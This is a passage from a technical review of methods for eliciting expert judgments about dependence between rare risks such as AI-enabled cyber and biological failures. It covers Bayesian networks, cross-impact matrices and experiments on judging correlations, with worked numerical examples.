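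Or the expert may say that governments might cut the staff who respond to both kinds of attack. Suppose these cuts have probability 0.25, are independent of D, and matter only if D happens:

| | P(A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|
| D, with staff cuts | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| D, without staff cuts | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| No D | 0.025 | 0.0125 |

The marginals are still 0.10 and 0.05, but P(B given A) is now 0.30. This requires believing that staff cuts raise the chance of a bad biological failure from 0.05 to 0.65, which many experts would find hard to defend.

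When an expert's direct judgment conflicts with the network, either can be wrong. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) gives an example of each, from a network of about 30 nodes built with a plant pathologist who advised apple growers on root damage. The pathologist first treated cold stress in the orchard and reports of cold stress in the region as separate effects of cold weather, then saw that they were related even when the weather was known. The network was missing a node for whether the region had in fact suffered cold stress. Henrion advises treating a failed independence judgment as a sign of a hidden variable. In the other case, the pathologist's estimate of a fungicide's value was well above the network's, and the pathologist accepted the lower figure after going through the calculation.

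Another source of disagreement is the question about what happens without the cause. *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009) warns that most experts answer it with the marginal. Asked for the chance that a non-smoker has throat cancer, they give the chance that anyone has it. In the worked example, this mistake would put 0.10 and 0.05 in the "no D" column. The marginals would rise to 0.16 and 0.08, and P(B given A) would fall to about 0.13. Because the experts have already agreed on the marginals, the analyst would notice. The analyst can also skip the question and calculate the answer:

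P(A given not D) = [P(A) − P(D) × P(A given D)] / (1 − P(D))

### The number of questions

An effect's table needs a row for every combination of its causes' states, and each row needs one fewer probability than the effect has states. Five yes/no causes of A need 2⁵ = 32 probabilities. If the causes and the effect all have three levels, the table needs 3⁵ × 2 = 486. The questions also become hard to picture. For one row, an expert might have to judge how likely a bad cyber failure is if capable AI is widely available, governments have cut security staff, testers have missed nothing, no state backs the attackers, and most companies use the same software supplier.

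The time this takes depends on the procedure. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a faster method that researchers designed for a model of cancer treatment after bad experiences with the usual ones. Their experts gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour, so 32 probabilities take 10 to 13 minutes, but that speed leaves no time to discuss and revise every number. Under the IDEA protocol, at 15 to 20 questions a day, 32 probabilities take about two days. *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) describes an IDEA study of British bees in which the organizers had planned causes with more than two states but cut them to two so that ten experts could finish 32 values in time.

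### Shortcuts for filling the table

The simplest shortcut is to redraw the diagram. If three of the five causes work by making attackers more capable, they can point to a new node, "capable attackers", which joins the other two causes as a parent of A. That takes 16 probabilities (8 for the new node and 8 for A) instead of 32. Henrion merged water stress and winter stress this way because the pathologist thought they had the same effects.

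Noisy-OR is the best-known formula for filling a table. Each cause that is present has its own chance of producing the effect, and the effect fails to happen only if every cause fails to produce it. A "leak" covers all the causes that nobody listed:

P(A given the causes present) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × the product of (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p₀) over those causes

Here p₀, the leak, is the probability of A when none of the listed causes is present, and pᵢ is the probability of A when cause i is the only listed cause present. With five causes, the formula needs six numbers. Henrion applied it to late growth in apple trees, with a leak of 0.1. The probability of late growth was 0.8 with late pruning alone and 0.6 with a warm fall alone. For both together, the formula gives 1 − 0.9 × (0.2/0.9) × (0.4/0.9) = 0.91, close to the pathologist's estimate of 0.9.

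The question's wording has to match the formula. Werner and colleagues give a version in which all other causes are absent, including unlisted ones. With a leak of 0.1, the warm-fall answer would then be 0.56 instead of 0.6, and the formula would use 1 − pᵢ without dividing by 1 − p₀. Werner and colleagues describe a small laboratory test in which people answered this kind of question more accurately than ordinary conditional ones.

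Noisy-OR assumes that no cause amplifies another. The staff cuts break this assumption because they do nothing alone but more than triple the chance of A when D happens. Using only the single-cause rows, noisy-OR gives 0.25 for A and 0.05 for B when both causes are present, where the expert said 0.85 and 0.65. The joint probability would be about 0.003 instead of 0.03. The analyst would notice a problem because P(A) would be 0.07 instead of 0.10, but would still need to ask about the combination. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, consider the assumption usually too strong for complex systems. They group interacting causes into one mechanism and treat only the mechanisms as independent. If D and staff cuts formed one group and the other three causes of A acted separately, seven numbers would be enough. Blomaard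 and colleagues cite a study in which noisy-MAX, the version for several levels, fitted up to half the tables in two of three networks.

Ranked nodes are for causes and effects with ordered levels, such as low, medium and high damage. Each level takes an equal slice of a scale from 0 to 1. The effect follows a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 1, with its center at

(w₁x₁ + … + w₅x₅) / (w₁ + … + w₅)

where x is the position of each cause on the scale and w its weight. Experts supply five weights and one number for the spread. Suppose AI ability is high, staff cuts are low, the weights are 3 and 1, and the spread is 0.2. With each cause at the middle of its slice, the center is 0.67, and the probabilities of low, medium and high damage are 0.05, 0.475 and 0.475. The method assumes that one rule holds across the whole table. An analyst who thinks damage is high only when every cause is high would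 replace the average with a weighted minimum.

Interpolation starts from a few rows and fills in the rest. In InterBeta, experts describe the effect when every cause is at its best and when every cause is at its worst. The analyst fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, to each of these rows. A row in between gets the parameters

α = W × α(best) + (1 − W) × α(worst), and the same for β

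where W, between 0 and 1, measures how close the row is to the best case and comes from the weights of the causes. This assumes that each cause pushes the effect steadily in one direction. For the largest table that Blomaard and colleagues tested, on sea ice in a polar bear model, InterBeta was more accurate than ranked nodes. Giving each cause its own weight improved the fit by nearly 30% and still needed 96% fewer numbers than the full table. But the researchers chose the weights that best reproduced a table they already had, and experts filling an empty table could not do that. A rival method, functional interpolation, needs a row for every combination of best and worst states. With yes/no causes that is the whole table, so it saves nothing.

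The weighted sum algorithm, which Das proposed in *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, uses expert judgments about situations that are easy to imagine. For each state of each cause, the expert imagines the other causes in the states that would normally accompany it and estimates the probability of the effect. The algorithm fills in every other row of the conditional probability table with a weighted average of these estimates. An average cannot exceed the largest of them, so this method also misses amplification unless one of the imagined situations already includes it.

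Experts can also fill in tables using a verbal scale. They still have to fill in every row, but each answer is quicker. The scale that US intelligence analysts use is too coarse for rare events, because "almost no chance" covers anything up to 5%. If an expert says that B has almost no chance without D, P(B given not D) could be anywhere from 0 to 0.05, and the marginal probability of B anywhere from 0.04 to 0.08.

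Non-parametric Bayesian networks don't need the conditional probability table. They suit quantities such as the damage totals X and Y. Experts give a marginal distribution for each quantity and a rank correlation for each arrow, and a copula combines these into a joint distribution. For an effect with five causes, experts give five correlations. As in a vine, each one after the first is conditional on the earlier causes, so the answers are always coherent.

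Suppose AI ability has a latent correlation of 0.72 with both X and Y, which gave a P(B given A) of 0.20 in the intermediate case. The expert adds staff cuts, independent of AI ability, with a conditional correlation of 0.5 with each. Under a Gaussian copula the latent correlation between X and Y becomes

0.72² + 0.5² × (1 − 0.72²) = 0.64

and P(B given A) rises to about 0.26. The drawbacks of copulas and vines carry over too: the choice of family still matters, and the fifth question has four conditions attached.

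### Drawing the diagram and agreeing on it

Experts seldom know the notation, so a modeler usually draws the diagram with them. Henrion started from the decision the network had to inform, whether to use the fungicide, and worked outward with questions such as "What could affect this?" and "What evidence would you look for?" The first diagram took about a day. For *Bayesian belief network modelling of household food security in rural South Africa*, the team first listed the variables in causal order. Members of a community advisory group then judged, for each variable in turn, which of the earlier ones would change their beliefs about it. For the worked example, the order might be D, staff cuts, A, B. When the group reached B, it would have to consider whether A had a direct link to it.

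BARD, an online system built for a US intelligence research program, guides groups through building and using a Bayesian network in six steps: exploring the problem, choosing variables, drawing arrows, entering probabilities, trying out scenarios, and writing a report (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020, *BARD*). Each step works like a modified Delphi, in which members make a private attempt, discuss it under pseudonyms and revise it. A facilitator assembles the group's version and has the final say on disagreements, though a group can instead adopt the network or report that members rate highest.

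Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, randomly assigned 256 people either to teams using the BARD software or to work alone with ordinary office software. Over five weeks, they wrote reports on three probability problems. The teams scored higher on every problem, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the control group's scores. These effects are very large, but they could come from the software, the teammates or both. In an earlier experiment, *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, people using the software without teammates outscored controls by about 0.8 standard deviations. In another experiment, people who saw and rated other participants' diagrams improved their own.

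The more serious limitation for AI threats is that the test problems supplied the probabilities. The teams showed they could draw a sensible diagram and reason correctly from given numbers, but the trial did not test whether they could estimate probabilities well for events nobody has seen.

When a group cannot agree on a diagram, the analyst can keep several, but averaging their results hides the disagreement. If one expert's network has only D and another's also includes staff cuts, their joint probabilities are about 0.016 and 0.030, and the average of 0.023 matches neither expert's account of the causes. Publications often don't explain how their diagrams were built. According to *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling*, experts helped build about two thirds of the network structures it reviewed, but only 70% of those had details of the process, and only half of these gave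 good detail.

### What a wrong or missing arrow does

If the group forgets the arrow from D to B, A and B become independent. The joint probability drops from 0.016 to 0.005, but both marginals can still be exactly right, so checking them will miss the error.

A wrong arrow can be even harder to spot. Suppose the group leaves out D and draws an arrow from A to B, with P(B given A) at 0.1625 and P(B given not A) at 0.0375. Every probability involving only A and B is the same as in the original network, but the two networks lead to different policy advice. In the new one, making cyber defenses unbreakable would also cut the probability of B from 0.05 to 0.0375. In the original, it would leave B at 0.05, while preventing D would cut B to 0.0125 and the joint probability of A and B to 0.0003.

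Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, measured the effect of deliberately deleting an arrow from a Bayesian network. Their network was based on about 205,000 Spanish health records, and in it anxiety has four causes and a table of 24 probabilities. Deleting the least harmful arrow halved the number of probabilities and changed the average row by 0.027. Merging two causes into one node left only eight probabilities and changed the average row by 0.021. These are best cases, because the researchers could compare every option with the true table. They warn that without the true table, the loss from deleting an influential cause is hard to detect.

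### Loops, false precision and missing causes

A Bayesian network cannot contain a loop, so it cannot directly represent feedback. For example, a bad cyber failure might lead governments to restrict AI, which would make later failures less likely. The usual solution is a dynamic network, which has a copy of each node for every period and arrows that run forward in time. *Guidelines for model adaptation* describes one for seagrass ecosystems, in which experts review the time scales as well as the arrows.

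In the worked example, suppose that D continues from one five-year period into the next with probability 0.9, and starts with probability 0.1 if it was absent. After a bad cyber failure in the first period, the chance of a bad biological failure in the second is 0.15. If governments respond to the cyber failure with restrictions that cut the 0.9 to 0.5, that chance falls to 0.09. Modeling the two periods requires a few more probabilities, and the network still leaves out any reaction within a period.

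False precision is a harder objection to answer. Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support*, filled in the same diagrams twice for one software organization, once with the weighted sum algorithm and once with ranked nodes. Both versions put the options that managers had chosen near the top, but their probabilities were quite different. The largest gap between the two versions' probabilities for any set of outcomes had a median of 0.30 in one model and 0.34 in the other, and in one case it was 0.89. The study covered only one organization, and its models rated value instead of rare disasters. But it suggests that a network can be good enough to rank the options while its probabilities still depend heavily on the shortcut used to fill it in.

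Henrion points out that an error in the probability of a cause shrinks as it passes along an arrow, because the analyst multiplies it by the difference the cause makes to the effect's probability, which is less than 1. If P(D) is really 0.3 instead of 0.2, P(A) rises only from 0.10 to 0.14. But the joint probability rises from 0.016 to 0.024, a tiny absolute change but a 50% relative increase, and for rare disasters the relative error is usually the one that matters. Errors can also grow when reasoning backward from evidence to causes. In the apple network, raising one probability from 0.025 to 0.10 moved the probability of a diagnosis from 0.33 to 0.67.

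The standard way to handle missing causes is a leak, the probability that an effect occurs without any of its listed causes. The 0.025 and 0.0125 in the worked example already act as leaks, since they cover everything that could cause A or B without D. But separate leaks assume that the unlisted causes of A are independent of the unlisted causes of B. If staff cuts affect both and the experts never think of them, the leaks can keep both marginals correct while P(B given A) stays at 0.16 instead of 0.30. An analyst can add a node for "anything else that would hit both fields", but the expert then has to estimate a probability for something nobody has named. Werner and colleagues describe a similar practice in risk analysis, where a single "common cause" stands in for many causes too varied to model one by one.

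## How cross-impact matrices build scenarios from pairwise judgments

A cross-impact matrix is a table of judgments on how each event or development affects each of the others. Experts fill it in pair by pair, and a computer works out what the pairs imply for whole combinations of events, called scenarios. Unlike a Bayesian network, a matrix can contain loops, in which A affects B and B affects A.

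*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) traces the method to a game called *Future*, which Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed in the mid-1960s as a promotional gift for Kaiser Aluminum. Each card described an event and gave its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, they flipped the card over to see how much to raise or lower the probabilities of other events. In 1968 Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program that played it many times and counted how often each event occurred.

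### From initial probabilities to simulated scenarios

For the worked example, the steps in Gordon's later version of the method would be as follows.

1. **Events.** The team lists the events, usually 10 to 40 of them. Here there are only A and B.
2. **Initial probabilities.** Experts give 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B.
3. **Pairwise impacts.** For each pair, in both directions, experts answer "If this event occurs, what is the new probability of that one?" Suppose they say 0.3 for B given A and 0.6 for A given B.
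4. **Adjustment.** The analyst checks the answers against the limits that probability theory sets, and the experts decide which answers to change.
5. **Conversion to odds.** The odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus its probability. The odds of B are 0.053 at first and 0.43 if A occurs, so A multiplies the odds of B by 8.1. If A does not occur, the odds of B fall, by a factor the analyst calculates.
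6. **Simulation.** The program picks an event at random, decides by a random number whether it occurs, and multiplies the odds of the remaining events accordingly. It goes on until it has decided every event, then starts again, thousands of times.

With two events, the simulation reproduces the experts' answers if they are coherent, so both failures happen in about 3% of the runs. With more events, it also has to combine impacts. If a third event also multiplied the odds of B by 8.1, B would have a probability of 0.78 when both A and the third event occurred. The experts never gave that number, which comes from the assumption that impacts on the odds multiply.

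The simulation also understates the effect of an event that the analyst makes certain to answer a "what if" question. In Gordon's chemical industry example, declining returns on conventional research have an initial probability of 0.20, which falls to 0.05 if much of the research moves to computers. When Gordon made the move to computers certain and reran the matrix, the probability came out at 0.13. This is about halfway between 0.20 and 0.05, because in roughly half the runs the program decides whether returns decline before it considers the move to computers. In the worked example, making A certain would give B a probability of about 0.175, although the expert said 0.3.

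Jackson and Lawton (1976) had misgivings about such practices in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*. They derived bounds on the probability that several events happen together, and these bounds could replace the simulation.

### What an initial probability already includes

An expert who gives B a probability of 0.05 may be allowing for the possibility that A happens, or may be assuming that it doesn't. Forecasters have used both readings. In the first applications, experts judged each event as if the others had not occurred, and the simulation added the others' influence afterward. In the other reading, which Gordon considers more elegant, experts already have the other events in mind. The initial probabilities are then marginals, and forecasters use the matrix to test whether they fit the conditional answers.

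If 0.05 is a marginal and P(B given A) is 0.3, P(B given not A) has to be (0.05 − 0.10 × 0.3) / 0.90, or about 0.022. An expert may well leave it at 0.05, which is the same mistake as giving a non-smoker the average risk of throat cancer, and incoherent. There are three ways to repair the answers:

| What the expert changes | New value | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| P(B given not A) | 0.022 | 0.03 |
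| P(B) | 0.075 | 0.03 |
| P(B given A) | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The last repair removes the dependence altogether, so the analyst shouldn't leave the choice to a program.

If 0.10 and 0.05 are instead the probabilities of each event when the other does not occur, 0.05 is the right value for P(B given not A). The marginals are then higher, 0.13 for A and 0.083 for B, and the joint probability is 0.039. The same three answers give a joint probability of 0.030 or 0.039, depending on what the expert meant by "the probability of B". The analyst can avoid this ambiguity by stating in the question what to assume about the other event.

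A similar confusion affects the impacts. In the chemical example, a large rise in the use of plastics raises the probability of government intervention from 0.20 to 0.30, presumably because the public demands protection. Intervention lowers the probability of the rise in plastics from 0.15 to 0.10. Both judgments make sense as statements about causes, but they cannot both be conditional probabilities, because the first implies a joint probability of 0.045 and the second implies 0.02. They therefore fail the inverse-probability check, although they pass the limits that Gordon checks.

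### Later probabilistic versions

Duperrin and Godet's SMIC (1974) also uses the question that the expert above got wrong. Experts give the initial probability of each event, its probability if another event occurs, and its probability if the other does not occur. The raw answers are rarely consistent with one another, so SMIC looks for scenario probabilities that obey the laws of probability and stay close to the answers. In 1974, the French consultancy SEMA carried out a cross-impact study of events that might affect air traffic at Paris up to 1990. Gordon's account of the study includes no comparison with what happened.

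Roponen and Salo, in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, define an impact as the ratio P(B given A) / P(B), which is 0.3/0.05 = 6 in their worked example. The ratio is the same in the other direction (0.6/0.10), so experts answer half as many questions and cannot fail the inverse-probability check. An expert can still give an impossible ratio, which in this example is anything above 10. Some errors can be much harder to see. For an invented island's electricity supply, Roponen and Salo wrote down a set of reasonable-looking ratios, and the joint probabilities for two of the factors added up to 1.014 instead of 1.

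Their program accepts such answers and finds the probabilities that fit them best. It can also show the analyst which answer is furthest from its fitted value, so the expert can reconsider it. Roponen and Salo used the method to study what 3D printing could mean for the Finnish Defence Forces, and turned the result into a Bayesian network.

But many different sets of scenario probabilities usually fit the pairwise answers equally well. Eleven factors with three outcomes each have 177,147 scenarios but at most 495 pairwise ratios. The program therefore needs a rule for selecting one set, and a rule that looks neutral may still skew the result. In the earlier example of three defense failures, the pairwise answers allowed the probability of all three happening to be anywhere from 0 to 0.02. Roponen and Salo describe one option, picking the distribution with the smallest squared distance from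 uniform. Here this gives 0.02, the highest possible value, because a uniform distribution over the eight combinations would give that outcome a probability of one in eight. The minimally informative principle that analysts use for copulas gives about 0.006, so an analyst who doesn't report the rule hides a roughly threefold difference.

### Cross-impact balances

In 2001, Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed a version without probabilities for subjects where experts have only qualitative knowledge. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out its mathematics. The analyst lists the main factors, or **descriptors**, and gives each a few possible **states**, also called variants. A **scenario** combines one state from each descriptor. Experts then judge how far each state of one descriptor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 (strongly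 hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).

The matrix below has three descriptors with two states each. The scores are made up, and each row shows how one state influences the states in the columns.

| | AI access: open | AI access: restricted | Cyber defenses: strong | Cyber defenses: weak | Bio defenses: strong | Bio defenses: weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI access: open** | | | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
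| **AI access: restricted** | | | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Cyber defenses: strong** | −2 | +2 | | | +1 | −1 |
| **Cyber defenses: weak** | +2 | −2 | | | −1 | +1 |
| **Bio defenses: strong** | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| **Bio defenses: weak** | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | | |

"AI access" means access to highly capable AI. Weak cyber defenses promote open access because thieves can steal and spread the models. Weak biological defenses promote restricted access because governments worry. Within each row, the scores for one descriptor's states add up to zero, since whatever promotes strong defenses hinders weak ones. Weimer-Jehle recommends this zero-sum rule but does not require it.

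To test a scenario, the analyst takes the rows for its states and adds up each column. The sum is the state's impact score. In symbols, if z is the scenario and C is the matrix,

score of state s of descriptor j = sum over the other descriptors i of C(state of i in z, s)

A scenario is consistent if, for every descriptor, no other state has a higher score than the one in the scenario. Ties are allowed.

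The scenario with open AI access and weak cyber and biological defenses is consistent because each of its states scores highest for its descriptor. For AI access, "open" gets +2 from weak cyber defenses and −1 from weak biological defenses, a total of +1, against −1 for "restricted". For cyber defenses, "weak" gets +2 from open access and +1 from weak biological defenses, a total of +3. For biological defenses, "weak" also scores highest, with +2. The next table shows the highest-scoring state and its score for each descriptor in all eight scenarios.

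| AI access | Cyber | Bio | Winner for AI access | Winner for cyber | Winner for bio | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Weak | Weak | Open, 1 | Weak, 3 | Weak, 2 | Yes |
| Open | Weak | Strong | Open, 3 | Weak, 2 | Weak, 2 | No |
| Open | Strong | Weak | Restricted, 3 | Weak, 3 | Tie | No |
| Open | Strong | Strong | Restricted, 1 | Weak, 2 | Tie | No |
| Restricted | Weak | Weak | Open, 1 | Tie | Tie | No |
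| Restricted | Weak | Strong | Open, 3 | Strong, 1 | Tie | No |
| Restricted | Strong | Weak | Restricted, 3 | Tie | Strong, 2 | No |
| Restricted | Strong | Strong | Restricted, 1 | Strong, 1 | Strong, 2 | Yes |

Two scenarios pass, one with open access and two weak defenses, the other with restricted access and two strong ones. The test can also reveal links that nobody entered directly. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances form opinions on a public question. Only 2 of the 243 combinations of opinions are consistent, and in both, Tom and Ray agree, although neither influences the other.

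### Consistent does not mean probable

A consistent scenario is a set of states that support one another. Consistency is not a measure of probability, so an inconsistent scenario can be more likely than a consistent one. In the worked example with P(B given A) at 0.3, the chance of exactly one bad failure is 0.09, three times the chance of both. An analyst who kept only the scenarios in which both defenses fail or both hold would leave out the most likely kind of disaster.

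The method also does not measure how strong the dependence is. Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying every score in a matrix by the same positive number leaves the results unchanged. If all the links in the matrix above were half as strong, the same two scenarios would pass. The output therefore cannot help anyone choose between 0.10 and 0.40 for P(B given A). Roponen and Salo similarly argue that methods without probabilities do not fit into probabilistic risk analysis.

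Some users treat a scenario's weight as a kind of probability. In a process called succession, the analyst starts from an inconsistent scenario and repeatedly changes its states to the winning ones until nothing changes. The weight of a consistent scenario is the number of starting points that end there, including itself. In the example, if all the mismatched descriptors change at once and ties stay as they are, four of the eight starting points end with everything bad and two with everything good. The other two turn into each other forever. If only the most mismatched descriptor changes at each step, the count is six to two. Both rules give the same consistent scenarios but different weights. Every starting point also counts equally, however unlikely it is and however the analyst divided up the states.

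### Uses on global risks and AI

ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, the method's home at the University of Stuttgart, lists energy, climate and sustainability research as its typical fields. The method's most ambitious use on global risks is the Polycrisis Core Model from the Cascade Institute in Canada (Homer-Dixon, 2026, *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0*). Its matrix has 1,832 scores for 11 descriptors, including world order, health, energy and the rollout of information technology. Of about 4.05 million scenarios for 2040, 11 are consistent. One, "Mad Max", is a global collapse, and another, the "Hope Attractor", combines strong democracy with low violence and a managed rollout of information technology.

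An earlier account by Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), also titled *Polycrisis Core Model*, calls the consistent scenarios the world's "most probable futures". The method does not support that claim, and the weights cannot be used as probabilities either. Between the two versions, the weight of the Hope Attractor rose from about 10,000 to 51,733 after the team switched from changing all mismatched descriptors at once to changing one at a time, with some jumps ruled out. The team must also have changed some scores, because the collapse scenario had a different energy system in each version, and a change of rule cannot cause that.

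The scores in this model express the team's confidence that one state promotes another, not the strength of the effect. A zero can mean either "no influence" or "we don't know", so the model treats a link that nobody understands as no link. Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect errors in the scores to be mostly unbiased and to cancel out, which is reasonable for slips but less so for beliefs that the whole team shares. They acknowledge that the team cannot reflect all worldviews, and they plan to publish the matrix so that anyone can try other scores. Nobody can compare the scenarios with the outcome before 2040.

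A new, inexpensive way to fill in a matrix is to simulate the expert panel with a language model. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had a single model play five experts debating Germany's energy transition. The simulated panel agreed on 15 descriptors with three states each, a score for every pair of states, and a confidence level for every score. The researchers then varied the scores at random, more widely where confidence was low, and counted how often a scenario stayed consistent. This is a good test of whether a result depends on a few uncertain scores, and human panels could use it too. But it cannot detect an error common to all the scores, and five experts played by one model are likely to have the same blind spots.

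The closest equivalent for advanced AI is a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, which used a related technique, morphological analysis, and expert groups modeled partly on Delphi. The Centre says the scenarios are not predictions. None of these studies gives a probability that one defense fails if another does.

### The World Economic Forum's map of links between risks

Surveys can collect pairwise judgments from far more people, if the questions are simple enough. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) surveyed 934 people from business, government, universities and other organizations. Each person saw 10 risks picked at random from a list of 33, and for each one chose up to five risks that it was likely to trigger. The published map shows a link only if at least 25% of respondents named it.

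The World Economic Forum reports that inequality was the most connected risk, closely followed by an economic downturn. In a separate question on severity, adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten. The survey also lists cyber insecurity and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards, which cover both fields of the worked example.

The map shows how many people think of a link, not how strong it is. All respondents could agree that a bad cyber failure raises the probability of a bad biological one from 0.05 to 0.3 and still leave it off the list, because five other consequences seem likelier. Respondents are also asked only which risks trigger which others. If a jump in AI ability causes both failures, they could draw two links from AI and none between the failures, even though the failures would be dependent. The map is therefore better for finding pairs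 worth asking experts about than for estimating P(B given A). The Forum says that the report does not offer predictions.

### Three-way effects and the choice of descriptors

Gordon acknowledged that the important interactions may involve three or more events, while the matrix covers only pairs. Asking about triples would be exhausting, since pairs alone require 90 conditional judgments for 10 events and 1,560 for 40. Gordon thought experts were likely to tire before finishing.

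Weimer-Jehle replied with a proof that cross-impact balances can represent any system with a finite number of states, including one with joint effects. The simplest case needs no extra descriptor, because the test for the winning state works as a threshold. Suppose bad cyber failures need both open AI access and cuts to security staff. Each condition adds +1 to the score for failure when present and −2 when absent. The total is −1 with one condition present and +2 with both, so failure wins only when both are present. More complicated effects need auxiliary descriptors that stand for combinations.

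This answers the objection in principle, but experts must already know about the joint effect to build it in, because pairwise questions will not reveal it. The difficulty remains in the probabilistic versions, where the chance of a triple failure depends on the rule the program uses to fill in what the pairwise judgments leave undetermined.

The choice of descriptors is a bigger problem. Suppose the panel adds government attention to the matrix above. Weak defenses in either field push attention toward "high" by 2, and strong ones push it toward "low" by 1. High attention pushes by 3 toward restricted access and toward strong defenses in both fields, and low attention has no effect. Adding this one hopeful descriptor removes the disaster from the results, because only one of the 16 scenarios is now consistent, the one with restricted access, strong defenses and low attention.

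A transparent matrix lets anyone see which descriptor produced a result and remove it, and outsiders will find the 1,832 scores of the Polycrisis Core Model easier to dispute than an expert's overall impression. But the method looks for equilibria and, as Ross and Ross acknowledge, does not explicitly model sudden breaks. A disaster can happen on the way to a stable state. For example, governments may well strengthen their defenses because a bad cyber failure and a bad biological one have already happened. An analyst asking about two defense failures within five years wants to know about the break that comes before the stable state.

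With the probabilistic matrix, experts at least estimate the right quantity, P(B given A). But the method relies on them judging conditional probabilities more accurately than initial ones, an assumption that Gordon still called unproved 26 years after the first program.

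## Laboratory experiments on judging correlation and conditional probability

Laboratory experiments can test part of that assumption, because an experimenter can choose quantities whose relationship is already known from data. In a typical experiment, participants answer a question about how two familiar quantities, such as the height and weight of students, are related. The experimenter converts each answer into a correlation and compares it with the data. Some experiments also check whether a person's answers are coherent, meaning that they can all be true together, though coherent answers can still be badly wrong.

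### Which form of question people answer best

The main comparison is *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000), which tested six forms of question in two studies. Participants gave a correlation directly, picked a point on a seven-point verbal scale, or answered a question about concordance, an expected percentile, a conditional probability or a joint probability. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were MBA students with some statistical training, and the pairs of variables included height and weight, individual stocks, and stock indices.

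Asking directly for the correlation worked best. The answers were the most accurate, varied less from person to person and were not prone to inconsistency, and students found the question easier than the others. Joint probabilities were the least accurate and often implied impossible correlations. Conditional probabilities ranked fourth of six for accuracy and were among the worst for coherence. Students rated these two forms the hardest. This is a problem for the worked example, where the analyst wants P(B given A), a conditional probability.

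Part of the direct question's advantage may come from the scoring. The experimenters converted every answer to a correlation, which magnifies errors in some kinds of answer more than others. For a pair with a latent correlation of 0.59, the right answer is 0.35 to the joint question at the medians and 0.70 to the conditional question. An answer that is 0.05 too low implies a latent correlation of 0.31 for the joint question, 0.45 for the conditional question and 0.54 for a question about rank correlation. An analyst who needs a probability has to convert in the other direction, and then the direct answer picks up extra error.

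Clemen and Reilly (1999) reported a smaller experiment in more numerical detail. They asked 58 business students about monthly returns for three pairs of stocks or indices. Each student saw the distribution of returns for each stock or index, but no plot of the paired returns.

| | Correlation in the data | Direct | Concordance | Expected percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 and Dow Jones | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
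| Chrysler and a car industry index | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Chrysler and Eli Lilly, a drug company | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Average error of one student | | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Difficulty, on a seven-point scale | | 3.00 | 3.76 | 3.78 |

The first three rows give the students' average estimates. These averages put the pairs in the right order with every form of question, so the questions clearly made some sense to the students. No form was more accurate than the others, although the direct question again seemed easiest.

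Individual students' estimates for Chrysler and Eli Lilly were off by 0.31 or 0.32 on average, while assuming no link would have given an error of only 0.17. A single person's estimate can therefore be worse than assuming independence when two quantities are weakly related, as cyber and biological failures might be.

An error of 0.25 also makes a large difference in the worked example. In the intermediate case, where P(B given A) is 0.20, the rank correlation between cyber damage X and biological damage Y is about 0.49 under a Gaussian copula. If an expert gives 0.24 instead, the implied P(B given A) falls to 0.11, and if the expert gives 0.74, it rises to 0.32. The joint probability therefore ranges from 0.011 to 0.032, and 0.25 is only the typical error of students judging well-known stocks.

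A different question did best in a later experiment, in which Revie, Bedford and Walls (2010) compared five techniques on pairs of quantities such as male and female life expectancy in the same country. People supposed that X had turned out higher than expected and then re-estimated Y. Werner and colleagues describe this technique as the most accurate, with no incoherent answers. The worst technique was to ask people how much learning Y would narrow their uncertainty about X. They often reported a negative correlation or none, though all the true ones were positive. Elsewhere in the same review, however, Werner and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for asking about the correlation directly. It seems that people do better with simple questions about the quantities than with questions about their own uncertainty, and that the best simple question is still unsettled.

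### Answers that contradict each other

Moskowitz and Sarin (1983), in *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, asked people for conditional and joint probabilities and found that many answers of both kinds broke the laws of probability. How often this happened depended partly on whether the question ran from cause to effect or from effect to cause, and on whether one event made the other more or less likely.

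Their remedy was a joint probability table, which reduced the number of inconsistent answers significantly. For the intermediate case it would look like this, with each probability written as a count out of 1,000 imagined five-year periods:

| | B happens | B does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| A does not happen | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

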